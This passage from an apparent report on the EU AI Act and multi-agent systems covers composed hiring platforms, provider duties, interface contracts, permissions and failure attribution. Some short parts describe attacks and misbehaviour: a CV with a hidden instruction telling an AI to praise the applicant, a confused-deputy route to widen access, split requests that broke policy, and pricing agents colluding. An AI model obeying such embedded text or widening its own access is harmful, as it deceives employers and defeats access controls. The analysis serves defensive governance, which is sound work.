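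The same rule applies to agents that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. If the software company with fifty sub-agents used them to shortlist job applicants, every sub-agent that contributed to the shortlist, even one that only extracted dates from CVs, would be part of the same high-risk system. Horion, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, calls the clarification "a particularly helpful signal" as agentic systems become more common.

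A component can stay outside the high-risk rules in two ways. If it performs a strictly procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system, it can keep its exemption as long as it is separable and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. If it is separable, enters service independently and contributes nothing to the high-risk purpose, the rules don't apply to it, so its provider has no exemption to document or register.

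Where an output goes therefore matters as much as the task that produced it. For example, a tool might turn CVs into structured records. The Act lists converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, and the European Commission would exempt a tool that organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search. But if the records go to a screener that scores applicants, a misread date could create a false career gap and lower someone's score. The tool then contributes to a score that influences the decision, so it would probably be part of the high-risk system.

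A scheduling tool could lose its exemption in the same way. The draft exempts a tool that arranges interviews, even if candidates use it to request accommodations such as a longer interview. If the employer let its interview-notes assistant read those requests, a request made because of illness could end up in the note a recruiter uses to reject the candidate. The scheduling tool would then no longer be separate from the assessment, even though its software had not changed.

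The draft is ambiguous about combinations that nobody planned. It describes intended purpose as the only test of whether a system falls under Annex III, yet the rule on combined systems refers to "combined intended purpose or joint outputs". If "or" has its ordinary meaning, joint outputs could bring a combination under Annex III even if no provider intended it. The sentence on agents suggests otherwise, because it requires an intended high-risk purpose. The ambiguity matters for the hiring platform because the suppliers of the screener and the video module may not have planned for another company's assistant to merge their scores.

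### The draft's status and the new dates

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a page from its AI Act service desk, describes the guidelines as a draft awaiting formal adoption, with a consultation that ran until 23 July 2026. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, but it does not appear to have done so by early December. Even a final version would not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

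The high-risk duties will apply later than originally planned. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI) amended the Act and has applied since 27 July 2026, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new date for Annex III systems, including recruitment tools, as 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

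The same timeline gives 29 May as the date the EU institutions adopted the amendment, but EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. The discrepancy does not affect when the duties begin.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. According to the European Parliament, by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

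Older systems may escape the duties for longer. The European Commission describes a transitional rule under which the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. Separate arrangements apply to public authorities. The draft gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, also the original starting date for the duties. For a composed system, it is unclear whose changes count. The CV screener might remain untouched for years while the employer adds an assistant that merges the screener's scores with others. Authorities would see no change if they looked only at the screener, but they might see a new design if they looked at the whole configuration.

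### Classifying the hiring platform

The table below applies the draft's rules and examples to the platform. The fourth column assumes that the assistant uses both scores, as it did for the rejected applicant.

| Component | Classified alone | Main reason | Classified as part of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV screener | High-risk, with no exemption | It scores applicants and profiles them | Inside the high-risk system |
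| Video-interview module | High-risk, with no exemption; possibly banned if it infers emotions | It scores applicants' spoken answers | Inside the high-risk system |
| Interview-notes assistant | Depends on what it does | Tidying a recruiter's notes may be exempt, but assessing a candidate is not | Inside the high-risk system |
| Feedback dashboard | Not high-risk | It summarises candidates' experience and evaluates nobody | Outside, while it remains separate from decisions about candidates |

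The screener is the easiest to classify. The European Commission's examples of high-risk uses include CV ranking and a background-check tool that flags unexplained employment gaps. Under the draft, that tool cannot be exempted because it profiles applicants. A screener that lowers a score for an eighteen-month gap does much the same.

The video module is also high-risk, because the draft's examples include systems that score spoken answers. If it also inferred a candidate's emotions from her face or voice, it might be illegal. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists emotion recognition in workplaces among the prohibited practices, and under the draft guidelines a prohibition overrides a high-risk classification. Giving a low score for slow speech is not necessarily emotion recognition, but inferring from it that a candidate lacks enthusiasm comes much closer.

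Whether the assistant is exempt depends on what it does. If it only corrected the grammar in a recruiter's assessment, it would be improving work that a person had already completed. If it set out an applicant's employment history unaltered, it would add no evaluation. But the European Commission's description of evaluating candidates includes "qualitative judgements derived from data inputs", and a note that describes an applicant as having "dated experience and little energy" is such a judgement. In writing that note, the assistant also evaluates her from her personal data, which is profiling, so it cannot be exempt.

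The assistant would fall inside the high-risk system, even if its notes sounded neutral, because it receives results from two tools that evaluate candidates, selects what to mention, and writes notes that the recruiter reads before deciding. The employer could weaken this connection by withholding both scores from the assistant and limiting it to the recruiter's own observations. Renaming it a "writing aid" would not weaken the connection if the recruiter still relied on its descriptions of candidates.

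The dashboard stays outside the boundary because it covers candidates' overall experience, reports after the process has finished and gives recruiters nothing about a particular applicant. The closest comparison in the draft is a tool that uses anonymised comments to monitor an employer's reputation, and the European Commission places that tool outside the recruitment category. The dashboard and the screener would not be one system merely because they appear on the same platform.

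Any of three changes could alter that. The supplier could show recruiters an individual's comments while her application was still open. It could use the comments to rate the recruiters, which might count as profiling them. Or it could send its findings directly to the screener, which would adjust its scores in response. If a manager read a quarterly summary and then changed the screener's settings, the position would be less clear, because the dashboard would affect later decisions about applicants only through the manager.

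Classifying the whole platform at once works better than classifying its parts separately, mainly because of the assistant. The screener and video module are high-risk either way, but an employer that assessed the assistant alone might decide that it only drafts text and is therefore not high-risk. A combined assessment includes the point where the two penalties combine. The high-risk class requires a provider to look for risks in the system that contains the double penalty, although it does not guarantee that anyone will find it.

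### Who becomes the provider

The draft says when to treat several components as one system, but not who the provider of that system is. The Act's general definition partly answers this. The employer is probably both provider and deployer of the assistant, because its staff developed the assistant, which it uses under its own name. Renting the underlying model from another company doesn't change this, because that company supplied a model and the employer built the system.

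Article 25(1) adds three ways in which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party can become a provider. It can put its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently. It can substantially modify a high-risk system that remains high-risk. Or it can change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

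An employer could change a system's intended purpose without writing any code. Suppose it bought a general-purpose chatbot instead of building an assistant, and its recruiters pasted candidates' scores into it and asked for assessments. If the chatbot's supplier had clearly and consistently excluded recruitment, the employer would probably have changed the intended purpose and become a provider. If the supplier had advertised the chatbot for assessing candidates, the chatbot would already be high-risk and the employer would only be a deployer. Two employers could therefore use equally capable chatbots for the same task and have very different duties because the suppliers marketed the chatbots differently.

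The combination of screener, video module and assistant is a harder case. The software vendor sells the platform and controls its connections, so if it promotes the platform as a base for customers' own assistants, it has arguably intended the combination. But the scores were not combined in a note until the employer built an assistant to do it. This second argument seems stronger when the vendor knew nothing about the assistant. The vendor would still be the provider of its screener, and the third party would ordinarily remain the provider of its module. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle such cases.

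The provider of the whole system will need information from the other suppliers. Article 25(4), as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

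This gives the employer a reason to reconsider avoiding provider status. As a provider, it could ask the model's developer and the software vendor for the agreement that the Act requires. As a deployer, it would receive the instructions that come with each high-risk system but would have to negotiate for anything more. The stronger position would come with a provider's duties, including responsibility for a result that depends partly on scoring methods the employer did not design.

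When a new provider replaces the original one, Article 25(2) requires the original provider to cooperate and supply the necessary information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company that had excluded recruitment in this way would not have to give its documentation to an employer that used the chatbot for recruitment anyway.

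### Changes after launch

Under Article 3(23), a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. A change is not substantial if the provider specified it in advance and documented it.

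The unannounced model update that led the assistant to call a candidate unmotivated is a difficult case. If the employer's assessment did not allow for a new model and the notes are now less accurate or more biased, the change looks substantial. But the developer altered only its own model and may not know the assistant exists, so treating it as the assistant's provider would be odd. The employer remains the provider of a system that no longer matches its assessment, and it has to notice the difference before it can respond.

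The employer could plan for this by stating in the assessment that the developer will replace the model from time to time, and by setting out the tests each new version must pass before recruiters use it. Stating only that "the model may change" should not be enough, because a provider could then count any change as foreseen without testing it. The plan also works only if the employer can keep using the old version while it tests the new one.

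Gradual change fits the definition less well. Nugteren objects that the Act treats modifications as discrete events, whereas agents may adapt continuously through stored memories or learning during long tasks. An assistant that remembers recruiters' edits might mention career gaps slightly more often each week, without an obvious modification in any single week. She asks the Commission for guidance on when such learning requires a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They recommend that providers start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects.

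### Analysing interactions

Under Article 72(2) of the Act, a provider that monitors a high-risk system after launch must, where relevant, analyse the system's interaction with other AI systems. This applies to the screener even if the assistant has a different provider.

The screener's vendor could therefore be expected to ask how the assistant uses the screener's scores. It might still miss the double penalty, because it would also need the video scores, the notes and the recruiter's decisions. Article 72(2) allows for monitoring data from deployers, but Nugteren points out that the Act has no mechanism for providers to share their findings when a harmful pattern spans several systems. The video module's third-party supplier would have the same difficulty. The employer is much better placed to detect the penalty, since both scores pass through its assistant and its recruiters make the decisions.

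Providers must also consider reasonably foreseeable risks before launch. Nugteren accepts that providers cannot test a system with every other system it might interact with, but argues that they will find it harder to call interaction risks unforeseeable as connections between different companies' agents become normal. A vendor that advertises a connection for customers' own assistants already has little excuse for never testing its screener with such an assistant.

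### Harm without a high-risk purpose

The rule on combined systems applies only when the components together serve a high-risk purpose. Nugteren welcomes it as a protection against circumvention but objects that it misses harms arising between separately controlled agents when no configuration serves such a purpose. Many agents are subject to few requirements under the Act, so no provider has to assess what they do collectively.

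Agents that help applicants write their CVs lie partly outside the rule. The European Commission excludes tools that tailor a CV to a vacancy, because the candidate, not the employer, starts and controls them. Suppose thousands of applicants use the same agent, and it describes career gaps in vague phrases that the screener happens to score well. An applicant who plainly states that she was ill then falls in the ranking, although neither the screener nor her CV has changed. The screener's provider should analyse this interaction under Article 72(2), but the CV agent's provider has no such duty.

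The Act applies less to hotels' pricing agents, because setting room rates is not an Annex III purpose. If several hotels' agents learned to keep prices high by watching one another, none of their providers would have a high-risk system to monitor. Treating the agents as one system would not change this, because the combined system would not have a high-risk purpose either.

The Act addresses some of this through its rules for models. Nugteren notes that the code of practice for general-purpose AI models lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies developers should evaluate. However, such an evaluation covers one model at a time, so it cannot show what happens when agents from five companies interact in a market.

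Her most far-reaching proposal is for the Commission to consider adding agents above certain thresholds of autonomy or capability to Annex III. She would treat autonomy as a matter of degree. An agent would be more likely to qualify if it could act on its own initiative long after the original instruction, or if it had access to sensitive tools, since an agent that can only query a search engine poses less risk than one that can use financial systems.

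The Commission could not legally apply such a threshold in every field. Nugteren relies on the Commission's power under Article 7 to expand Annex III, but Article 7(1), as adopted in 2024, limits that power to systems intended for use in areas the annex already lists. The Commission could probably use it to cover autonomous recruitment agents, but the EU's legislators would have to amend the Act to cover hotel pricing.

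A threshold based on autonomy could also miss simple systems that cause harm together. For example, the pricing software that apparently raised German petrol stations' margins did not need to plan or use a wide range of tools. Classifying each agent as high-risk would give each provider duties for its own agent, but might not give anyone a view of the whole market.

Nugteren's testing proposals address that problem more directly. Where providers can foresee that their systems will interact with others, she would require them to test behaviour under competitive pressure, under conflicting instructions and alongside systems with different objectives. Some of these tests would take place in environments shared by several providers. Model developers would document what they know about interactions and state what they have not tested. System providers and deployers, who can see the actual setting,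 would do most of the testing. This division is sensible, but it assumes that deployers have the skill and access to run such tests, which a small hotel probably lacks.

She also recommends standards for verifiable agent identifiers and for logs that work across providers. Providers would have to tell users when several agents contributed to an output, and buyers would receive templates for specifying coordination safeguards and logging before they purchase an agent. She wants pilots before the EU writes detailed standards, and joint investigations when an incident involves several providers.

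Nugteren does not think the AI Act should cover every harm of this kind. She suggests that competition law may be better suited to cartel-like collusion, and that other risks may need rules specific to energy, healthcare or finance. There is a good case for this, since a competition authority can investigate all the sellers in a market without first deciding whether any of their agents is high-risk, and it already knows how to judge whether prices have harmed customers. Extending the high-risk rules to every pricing agent would burden many harmless businesses and might still leave each provider examining only its own product.

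EU competition law also has a gap. It prohibits agreements and concerted practices between companies, but a company does not ordinarily break it just by adapting to its competitors' published prices. Real sellers whose agents behaved like those in Anthropic's pricing game might fall outside both laws, because the agents would have no high-risk purpose and the sellers would have made no agreement.

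Sector rules can place a duty on the operator of a venue where automated systems interact. EU financial law, for example, requires trading venues to be able to halt or constrain trading when prices move sharply, so a venue can interrupt a feedback loop without knowing which algorithm started it. An online marketplace could have a similar duty for sellers' pricing agents. This approach is harder to apply when a traveller's agent and a hotel's agent deal with each other directly, because there is no venue operator to regulate.

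## Governing what crosses the boundary: interfaces, permissions and agreements

Under the AI Act, an employer can become the provider of a hiring system without gaining the power to rewrite the CV screener inside it. The employer can still set conditions on what passes between the screener and the employer's own assistant. Maier thought that designers who cannot give orders have the most leverage at the interfaces. Engineers have a precise way to specify what an interface must deliver.

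### Promises with conditions

In an assume-guarantee contract, a supplier promises that its component will deliver a certain result, provided the inputs meet stated conditions. If they don't, the supplier promises nothing. The idea comes from proofs about computer programs. In 1969 Tony Hoare showed how to reason from what is true before a piece of code runs to what is true afterwards, and in the early 1980s Cliff Jones extended the method to programs that run at the same time and interfere with one another.

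In symbols, a contract is a pair (A, G), where A is the set of situations the component assumes and G is the set of results it guarantees. A component honours its contract if every result it produces in those situations belongs to G. One component can safely feed another if its guarantee meets the other's assumption, that is, if G₁ ⊆ A₂ for the data that passes between them. This check uses only the contracts, so an employer can do it without seeing how a supplier's product works.

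The contracts below are invented, and real ones would be longer.

| | CV screener | Interview-notes assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes | A readable CV that gives the month when each job started and ended; a list of the vacancy's essential requirements | A CV score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more exactly when the applicant meets the essential requirements; a similar video score; reasons for both; no single circumstance has lowered both scores |
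| Guarantees | A whole-number score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more exactly when the applicant meets the essential requirements; a list of reasons for lost points | A note of at most 200 words that reports each score with its reasons and draws no conclusion about health or motivation |

The screener's contract covers everything the assistant needs to know about the CV score. But nobody guarantees that the same circumstance hasn't lowered both scores. The software vendor sees only the CV score and the third party only the video score. Both suppliers could honour their contracts and the rejected applicant would still lose points twice for her illness.

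The employer can therefore find the double penalty on paper before anyone applies for a job, but only if someone has written the assumption down. Comparing the two lists of reasons would not be enough, because one would mention an eighteen-month gap and the other slow speech, and neither supplier knows that the same illness caused both. A better fix is for both suppliers to guarantee that gaps and speaking speed never lower a score. That would resolve this applicant's case, but other circumstances could still count twice. If the suppliers refuse, the employer can keep the scores out of the assistant.

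A contract also needs a rule for inputs that break its assumptions. If a CV gives only years, with one job ending in 2023 and the next starting in 2024, the gap could be anything from a few days to almost two years. The screener should then return an error instead of estimating the gap.

### When a supplier changes its model

Suppose the vendor replaces the model behind the screener. The new version ranks applicants better for most customers, but it scores more strictly, so an applicant who would have scored 63 now scores 58. The connection accepts the new score because it is still a whole number between 0 and 100. The assistant then falsely writes that she lacks an essential requirement.

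A new version can safely replace an old one if it assumes no more than the old one (A ⊆ A′) and, wherever the old assumptions hold, guarantees at least as much (G′ ⊆ G). The stricter screener fails this test because a score below 60 no longer shows that an applicant does not meet the requirements. If the vendor had promised only that everyone who scores 60 or more meets the requirements, the stricter version would have complied with the contract, even though qualified applicants lost out.

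Both sides also need a way to test the promise. They could agree on 200 reference CVs that experienced recruiters have already graded, and on how often the screener may disagree with the recruiters. The vendor would run every new version on these CVs before releasing it. Good results wouldn't prove that the screener treats other applicants correctly, but the companies would at least have a shared test of what a score of 60 means.

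The employer has to hear about a new version early enough to act. Morris and colleagues proposed that owners announce changes in functionality as well as in interfaces, and an agreement with an AI supplier should list what counts as a change in functionality. The list should include a new model, new instructions to the model, a different cut-off, an extra source of data and a new subcontractor, since any of these can alter the scores while the interface stays the same.

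The notice period has to be longer than the employer's tests, so two weeks is too short if the employer needs three weeks to run its test applications and read the resulting notes. The vendor should keep the old version running in the meantime, and the employer should have the right to stay on it, or to end the contract, if the new version fails. Urgent security repairs need an exception, with notice afterwards. The vendor also has to obtain the same notice from its model supplier, because it can only warn the employer about changes it knows of.

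Suppliers can reasonably object that running several versions for hundreds of customers is expensive. A small employer has little bargaining power and can't appeal to common practice either. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (Beheshti, Chang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that there are no established practices for versioning agents, detecting changes in their behaviour or managing them after a model update.

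An employer that cannot get notice of updates can check for them itself. With the supplier's permission, it can submit the same reference applications every week and compare the scores. If the screener always gives the same CV the same score, a single changed score reveals an update. The assistant's notes vary from run to run, so the employer would have to compare many of them and might still miss a small change.

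### Why free text is harder

The assistant's guarantees are much harder to enforce than the screener's. Software can check that a note has at most 200 words, but deciding whether it draws a conclusion about someone's health takes judgement. "She has been away from the field" could be a plain fact or a hint about her health. The employer could have a second language model judge every note, but that model may make the same mistakes as the first.

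A supplier also can't realistically promise that a language model will never break such a rule, so the guarantee has to be a limit on how often it does. If the screener breaks its contract for 3% of applicants and the assistant for 2%, up to 5% of applicants could be affected. Those rates hold only for inputs like the ones in the tests. If the vendor's update makes the screener stricter, it will produce more low scores, and the assistant may speculate more often when a score is low. The update could then invalidate the assistant's guarantee even though nobody has changed the assistant.

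The assumptions are no easier to write, because a CV is also free text and no list of conditions covers everything it might contain. For example, an applicant can hide a sentence in it that instructs any AI system to describe her as outstanding.

Beheshti and colleagues contrast AI agents with older web services, whose owners published machine-readable descriptions of what each service accepted and returned. Agents' owners instead advertise abilities in "unverified, non-binding natural language descriptions". The paper proposes contracts that would also cover the types of goal an agent accepts, how uncertain its results are and how its owner can withdraw a delegated task. The researchers, who work in service computing, have not tested the proposal.

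A more modest remedy is to have agents exchange less information in prose. Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents fill in a form with fixed fields. In their example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that is accurate but omits the departure airport and cabin class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. With a form, the two empty fields would have stopped the booking until someone filled them in.

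Two companies can fill in the same "deadline" field and mean different things by it, so Reid and colleagues would have them agree on definitions as well as formats. In the interview notes, the employer could replace the description of the candidate with fields for each score, the reasons for it and the recruiter's own comments. The notes would be less readable, but the assistant would have no field in which to write "little energy".

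### One permission, from recruiter to calendar

Permissions cross interfaces too. Suppose the employer adds an orchestrator to its hiring platform, and a recruiter uses it to arrange a second interview. The recruiter is allowed to read the applicant's file and all the interviewers' calendars. The orchestrator gives the job to a scheduling sub-agent, which only needs to see when two interviewers are free next week and to create one meeting. The sub-agent then calls an outside company's calendar service, which needs no more access than the sub-agent has.

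The permission should therefore shrink or stay the same at every step. But the employer's IT staff may save time by giving all the agents one shared account. The sub-agent can then read every calendar in the company, and the calendar service can identify only the shared account, not the recruiter who started the task.

An agent's access can also widen when it makes a request to another agent. A sub-agent that isn't allowed to read applicants' files could ask for their contents from a document agent that is. If the document agent treats any request from another agent as approved, the sub-agent gets the information despite the restriction. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at each sensitive action, instead of accepting the previous agent's request as proof of it.

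Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, argues that these problems would remain even if nobody could trick an agent with hidden instructions. The paper describes three faults that engineers found and fixed in a commercial AI platform. When the platform failed to tie a user's session to one workspace, it fell back on a general login, which gave access to material outside the workspace. Another part reported that a user had entered a workspace correctly even though the necessary restriction had not taken effect. The platform also checked the credentials of add-on software without verifying that the software was genuine.

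None of the three faults involved an attacker. Competent engineers had made ordinary choices, such as keeping a service running after an error. The repair for the first two was to refuse access whenever the restriction failed. Tallam accepts that three cases from one platform do not prove the general argument, but they make it plausible that permissions widen in everyday use.

Permissions can also go out of date during a task. Reid and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent that negotiates for several days with a limit of $20,000. Partway through, its owner realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal for more than $10,000. Checking at every step would have prevented this, but it would sometimes stop a task halfway. Tallam regards the timing of checks as a decision for the organisation's management,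 since each choice has a different drawback.

Many systems give permissions an expiry time to limit how long software can keep using them after they are withdrawn. This works poorly for fast software. An agent that makes ten calls a second could make 600 unauthorised calls if its permission were withdrawn a minute before it expired. If the agent had to renew the permission after every ten calls, it could make at most ten. Tallam cites an analysis by Parakhin in which limiting permissions by number of uses instead of time reduced unauthorised operations by a factor of 120.

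Permissions that are each correct can together allow something nobody approved. The scheduling agent may need to know that an applicant has requested a longer interview, and another agent may need to know about the gap in her CV. An agent that combines the two could infer that she has been ill. Tallam calls this aggregation inference and considers it unsolved in general. Tallam cites a study in which an attack split legitimate requests into parts that were each harmless but together broke security policy. The attack succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios.

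Enforcing rules outside the model seems to help. Tallam reports that a system by Palumbo and colleagues, which tracks how each result depends on earlier ones and blocks actions that break a rule, raised compliance with policy from 48% to 93%. Tallam also reports no violations when the system enforced the rules deterministically, but doesn't explain how that fits with the 93%. In other work that Tallam cites, permission tokens that can only become narrower as agents pass them on withstood all 600 attempted attacks, and each check took about 0.05 milliseconds. The time a check takes is therefore a weak reason to check only once, although 600 attempts are little evidence of how well the tokens would withstand attackers who have studied the design.

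### What the agent protocols settle

Developers increasingly connect agents through two open protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects AI applications to tools and data. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), monthly downloads of MCP's software kits have passed 400 million. Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to other agents.

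Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, makes authorization optional. Where a server supports it, software connects with an access token, a kind of digital pass. The server must check that the token names it as the intended recipient, and it must not accept or pass on any other token. If the calendar service in the recruiter's example were an MCP server, it could not reuse the sub-agent's token to open a third company's system. It would need a new token, and unless somebody recorded the recruiter in it, the third company could not tell from the token that the permission came from the recruiter.

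The specification also recommends that software request only the permissions it needs. When a task needs more, the software requests the new permissions together with its earlier ones, because an agent could otherwise lose access it still needs. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that long tasks can span several systems and need extra privileges as new information arrives. Permissions therefore accumulate during a long task, so the employer should issue a separate token for each task and let it expire when the task ends.

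MCP doesn't specify how the server that issues tokens works internally, so the employer still has to decide which recruiters can delegate what. MCP also does little about the stricter CV screener. Under the July changes listed by Model Context Protocol (2026), every request carries the protocol version, and the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) includes a formal policy for retiring old features. Both concern only the protocol itself, so a supplier can follow them and still change what its tool does without notice.

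According to the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A standardises agent cards, tasks, messages and artifacts. An agent card describes what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A task is a unit of work with a recorded state, messages carry the content of the exchange, and artifacts are the results. Each agent's tools, memory, model and plan stay hidden from the other agents, which the A2A specification calls "opaque execution". For security, the specification relies on established business practice.

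Hiding these details lets companies cooperate without revealing how their products work, but it leaves customers dependent on the card's description. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists a way to verify digital signatures on cards. A valid signature shows who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the description is true, because a supplier can sign an exaggerated one.

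A traveller's agent could use A2A to find a hotel's agent, log in, request a late checkout and track the request until the hotel's agent marks it complete. A2A wouldn't establish whether the hotel's agent had permission to agree, or whether "late" meant one o'clock or four. Beheshti and colleagues describe MCP and A2A as "scaffolds, not foundations" because neither supplies contracts about capabilities, rules for delegation or evidence of compliance. Tallam cites an analysis of more than 177,000 MCP tools in which no single defence covered more than 34% of the threats, while a combination covered 91%.

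### Two instructions over Überlingen

Components can follow their own rules, exchange correctly formatted messages and still issue conflicting instructions. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system whose units contact each other and choose opposite manoeuvres. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft.

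According to the official 2004 report by Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation, the controller noticed the danger late and instructed the Tupolev to descend about 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction, so both aircraft descended. TCAS did not send its instructions to the controller, and he did not register the Boeing crew's radio message about their descent.

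In contract terms, TCAS could guarantee separation only on the assumption that both crews followed it, and the rules did not make that assumption safe. Investigators found the rules incomplete and partly contradictory. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, which could lead a crew to put the controller first. Two aircraft had nearly collided over Japan in January 2001 after a similar conflict between a controller's instructions and TCAS's. The Überlingen collision also had other causes. The controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, and maintenance work had reduced the warnings available to him.

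In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures so that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller instructs them otherwise. This makes sense because TCAS coordinates both aircraft, while a controller in an emergency may be speaking to only one of them. The change worked because the organization had authority over international procedures and could settle the question for every airline.

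The hiring platform could have the same gap, with much less at stake. Suppose the employer's orchestrator keeps every application open until a recruiter has read it, while the vendor's software closes any application that scores below 40. Both instructions are reasonable, but if nobody has decided which prevails, the result may depend on which arrives first. The agreement between the two companies should specify which instruction prevails. It should also require notifying whoever manages the overridden system, because the vendor's staff might otherwise see an open application and close it again.

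### Who can apply each control

Reid and colleagues group their controls by who can apply them. The table covers the six that matter most at an interface. Some entries for settings without a shared authority are inferences from what the report indicates a single organisation can do on its own.

| Control | One organisation governs every agent | Several organisations share a framework | No shared authority |
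|---|---|---|---|
| Structured handoffs | It sets the format | The framework enforces a format, and the agreement defines the terms | Each organisation can reject anything outside its own format |
| Rollback | It restores an earlier state | The agreement provides cancellation periods and a way to settle disputes | Each can restore its own records but cannot recall what it has sent |
| Shared identity | It links every agent to a named owner | A common system lets participants check who is behind an agent | Some agents carry voluntary credentials |
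| Joint monitoring | It can monitor every agent | Participants pool data to find patterns that none can see alone | Each sees its own side and whatever others choose to share |
| Circuit breakers | It limits its agents' actions and spending | The platform pauses activity when the total passes a threshold | Each can stop only its own agents |
| Conditions of entry | It chooses which agents to connect | The agreement sets standards of conduct and requires joint tests | Each decides whom to deal with and how much to risk |

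An agent's actions are harder to roll back when they involve another company. Inside one organisation, software can save its state at intervals and return to the last good one. But when a purchasing agent places an order with a supplier, the supplier may ship the goods or hire a subcontractor before the buyer tries to cancel. The buyer then depends on a cancellation period that both companies agreed in advance. A delay before each deal takes effect makes cancelling easier, but reduces some of the speed that made automation attractive.

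Joint monitoring can't rely on voluntary reports, because sellers whose pricing agents keep prices high together have no reason to report it. Reid and colleagues would therefore make data sharing a condition of taking part in the marketplace. The marketplace could then look for prices that move together and suspend the agents concerned. Reid and colleagues would also keep secret the exact thresholds for circuit breakers on a shared resource, because an agent that knew them could stay just below them. However, honest participants then couldn't predict when the platform would stop them.

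On the hiring platform, the software vendor could run most of the shared controls. It could require a common format for scores, register every component's owner and suspend a supplier that changed its model without notice. The employer would need a contract that obliges the vendor to do these things, and a large employer would probably find that easier to get than a small one.

Reid and colleagues present the controls as options and give little evidence of how well they work. They rank structured handoffs among the most useful measures but report no trial comparing the same system with and without them. Most of their figures measure failures instead. For example, language models revealed private information in about 40% of tests on summarising meetings, even when explicitly instructed to protect it. That study dates from 2023, so the rate may be out of date, but it is a good reason to withhold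 private data from an agent instead of relying on an instruction. The enforcement systems that Tallam cites have better evidence, but they address permissions and would not detect a badly calibrated score.

### When nobody has authority over both sides

In an open environment, no common agreement binds the agents that meet. Reid and colleagues describe two ways for an organisation to take part. It can restrict its agent to a narrow task with few tools and fixed procedures, which is safer but makes the agent much less flexible. Or it can deploy a more capable agent that deals with others through voluntary standards for identity and reputation.

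The voluntary route depends on institutions that mostly don't exist yet. The technical standards for digital credentials are mature, but agents have no equivalent of Let's Encrypt, the free service that made security certificates nearly universal on websites. Credentials are also hard to withdraw when nobody keeps a list of everyone who might rely on them. Issuers can make credentials expire quickly, but short lifetimes are awkward for an agent that runs for months.

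Reputation scores can't replace identity, because one owner can register many agents and have them recommend one another. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. Owning many agents isn't dishonest in itself, but anyone who counted each agent's recommendation as an independent opinion would be badly misled.

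Public collections of tools raise a similar difficulty. Reid and colleagues cite research from the UK's AI Security Institute in which the share of MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. If a tool there starts to copy the data that passes through it, there may be no review board to remove the tool. Its publisher can sign each release so that users can check where it came from, which helps against impostors but not against a dishonest publisher.

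A hotel can still protect itself against a traveller's agent without knowing who sent it. It can let its booking agent grant late checkouts only within fixed limits on time and price, take payment before confirming, and prevent text in the other agent's messages from changing the booking agent's instructions. These measures would not help if thousands of travellers' agents switched to the same hotel after one small price cut, then all left when it raised its prices. Reid and colleagues suggest delays and automatic pauses for such swings, but without a common platform, nobody can impose them on every hotel and traveller.

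## Finding which component failed: records and failure attribution

Limits and pauses at the interfaces prevent some failures. When a failure still happens, somebody has to work out which component caused it and at which step, which researchers call failure attribution. Attribution depends on records, and in a system of systems several organisations keep them.

### The record of one rejection

To reconstruct a result, an investigator needs the version, settings and permissions of every component that took part, and what each one received and returned. The record should also show when work passed from one component to another and what people approved or changed. The table shows such a record for the applicant whose illness counted against her twice. The last column is inferred from who runs each component.

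| Part of the record | In her case | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | Her CV, the vacancy's requirements and her video interview | The employer and the software vendor; the third party for the video |
| CV screener's version and settings | The model, the cut-off and the penalty for gaps | The software vendor |
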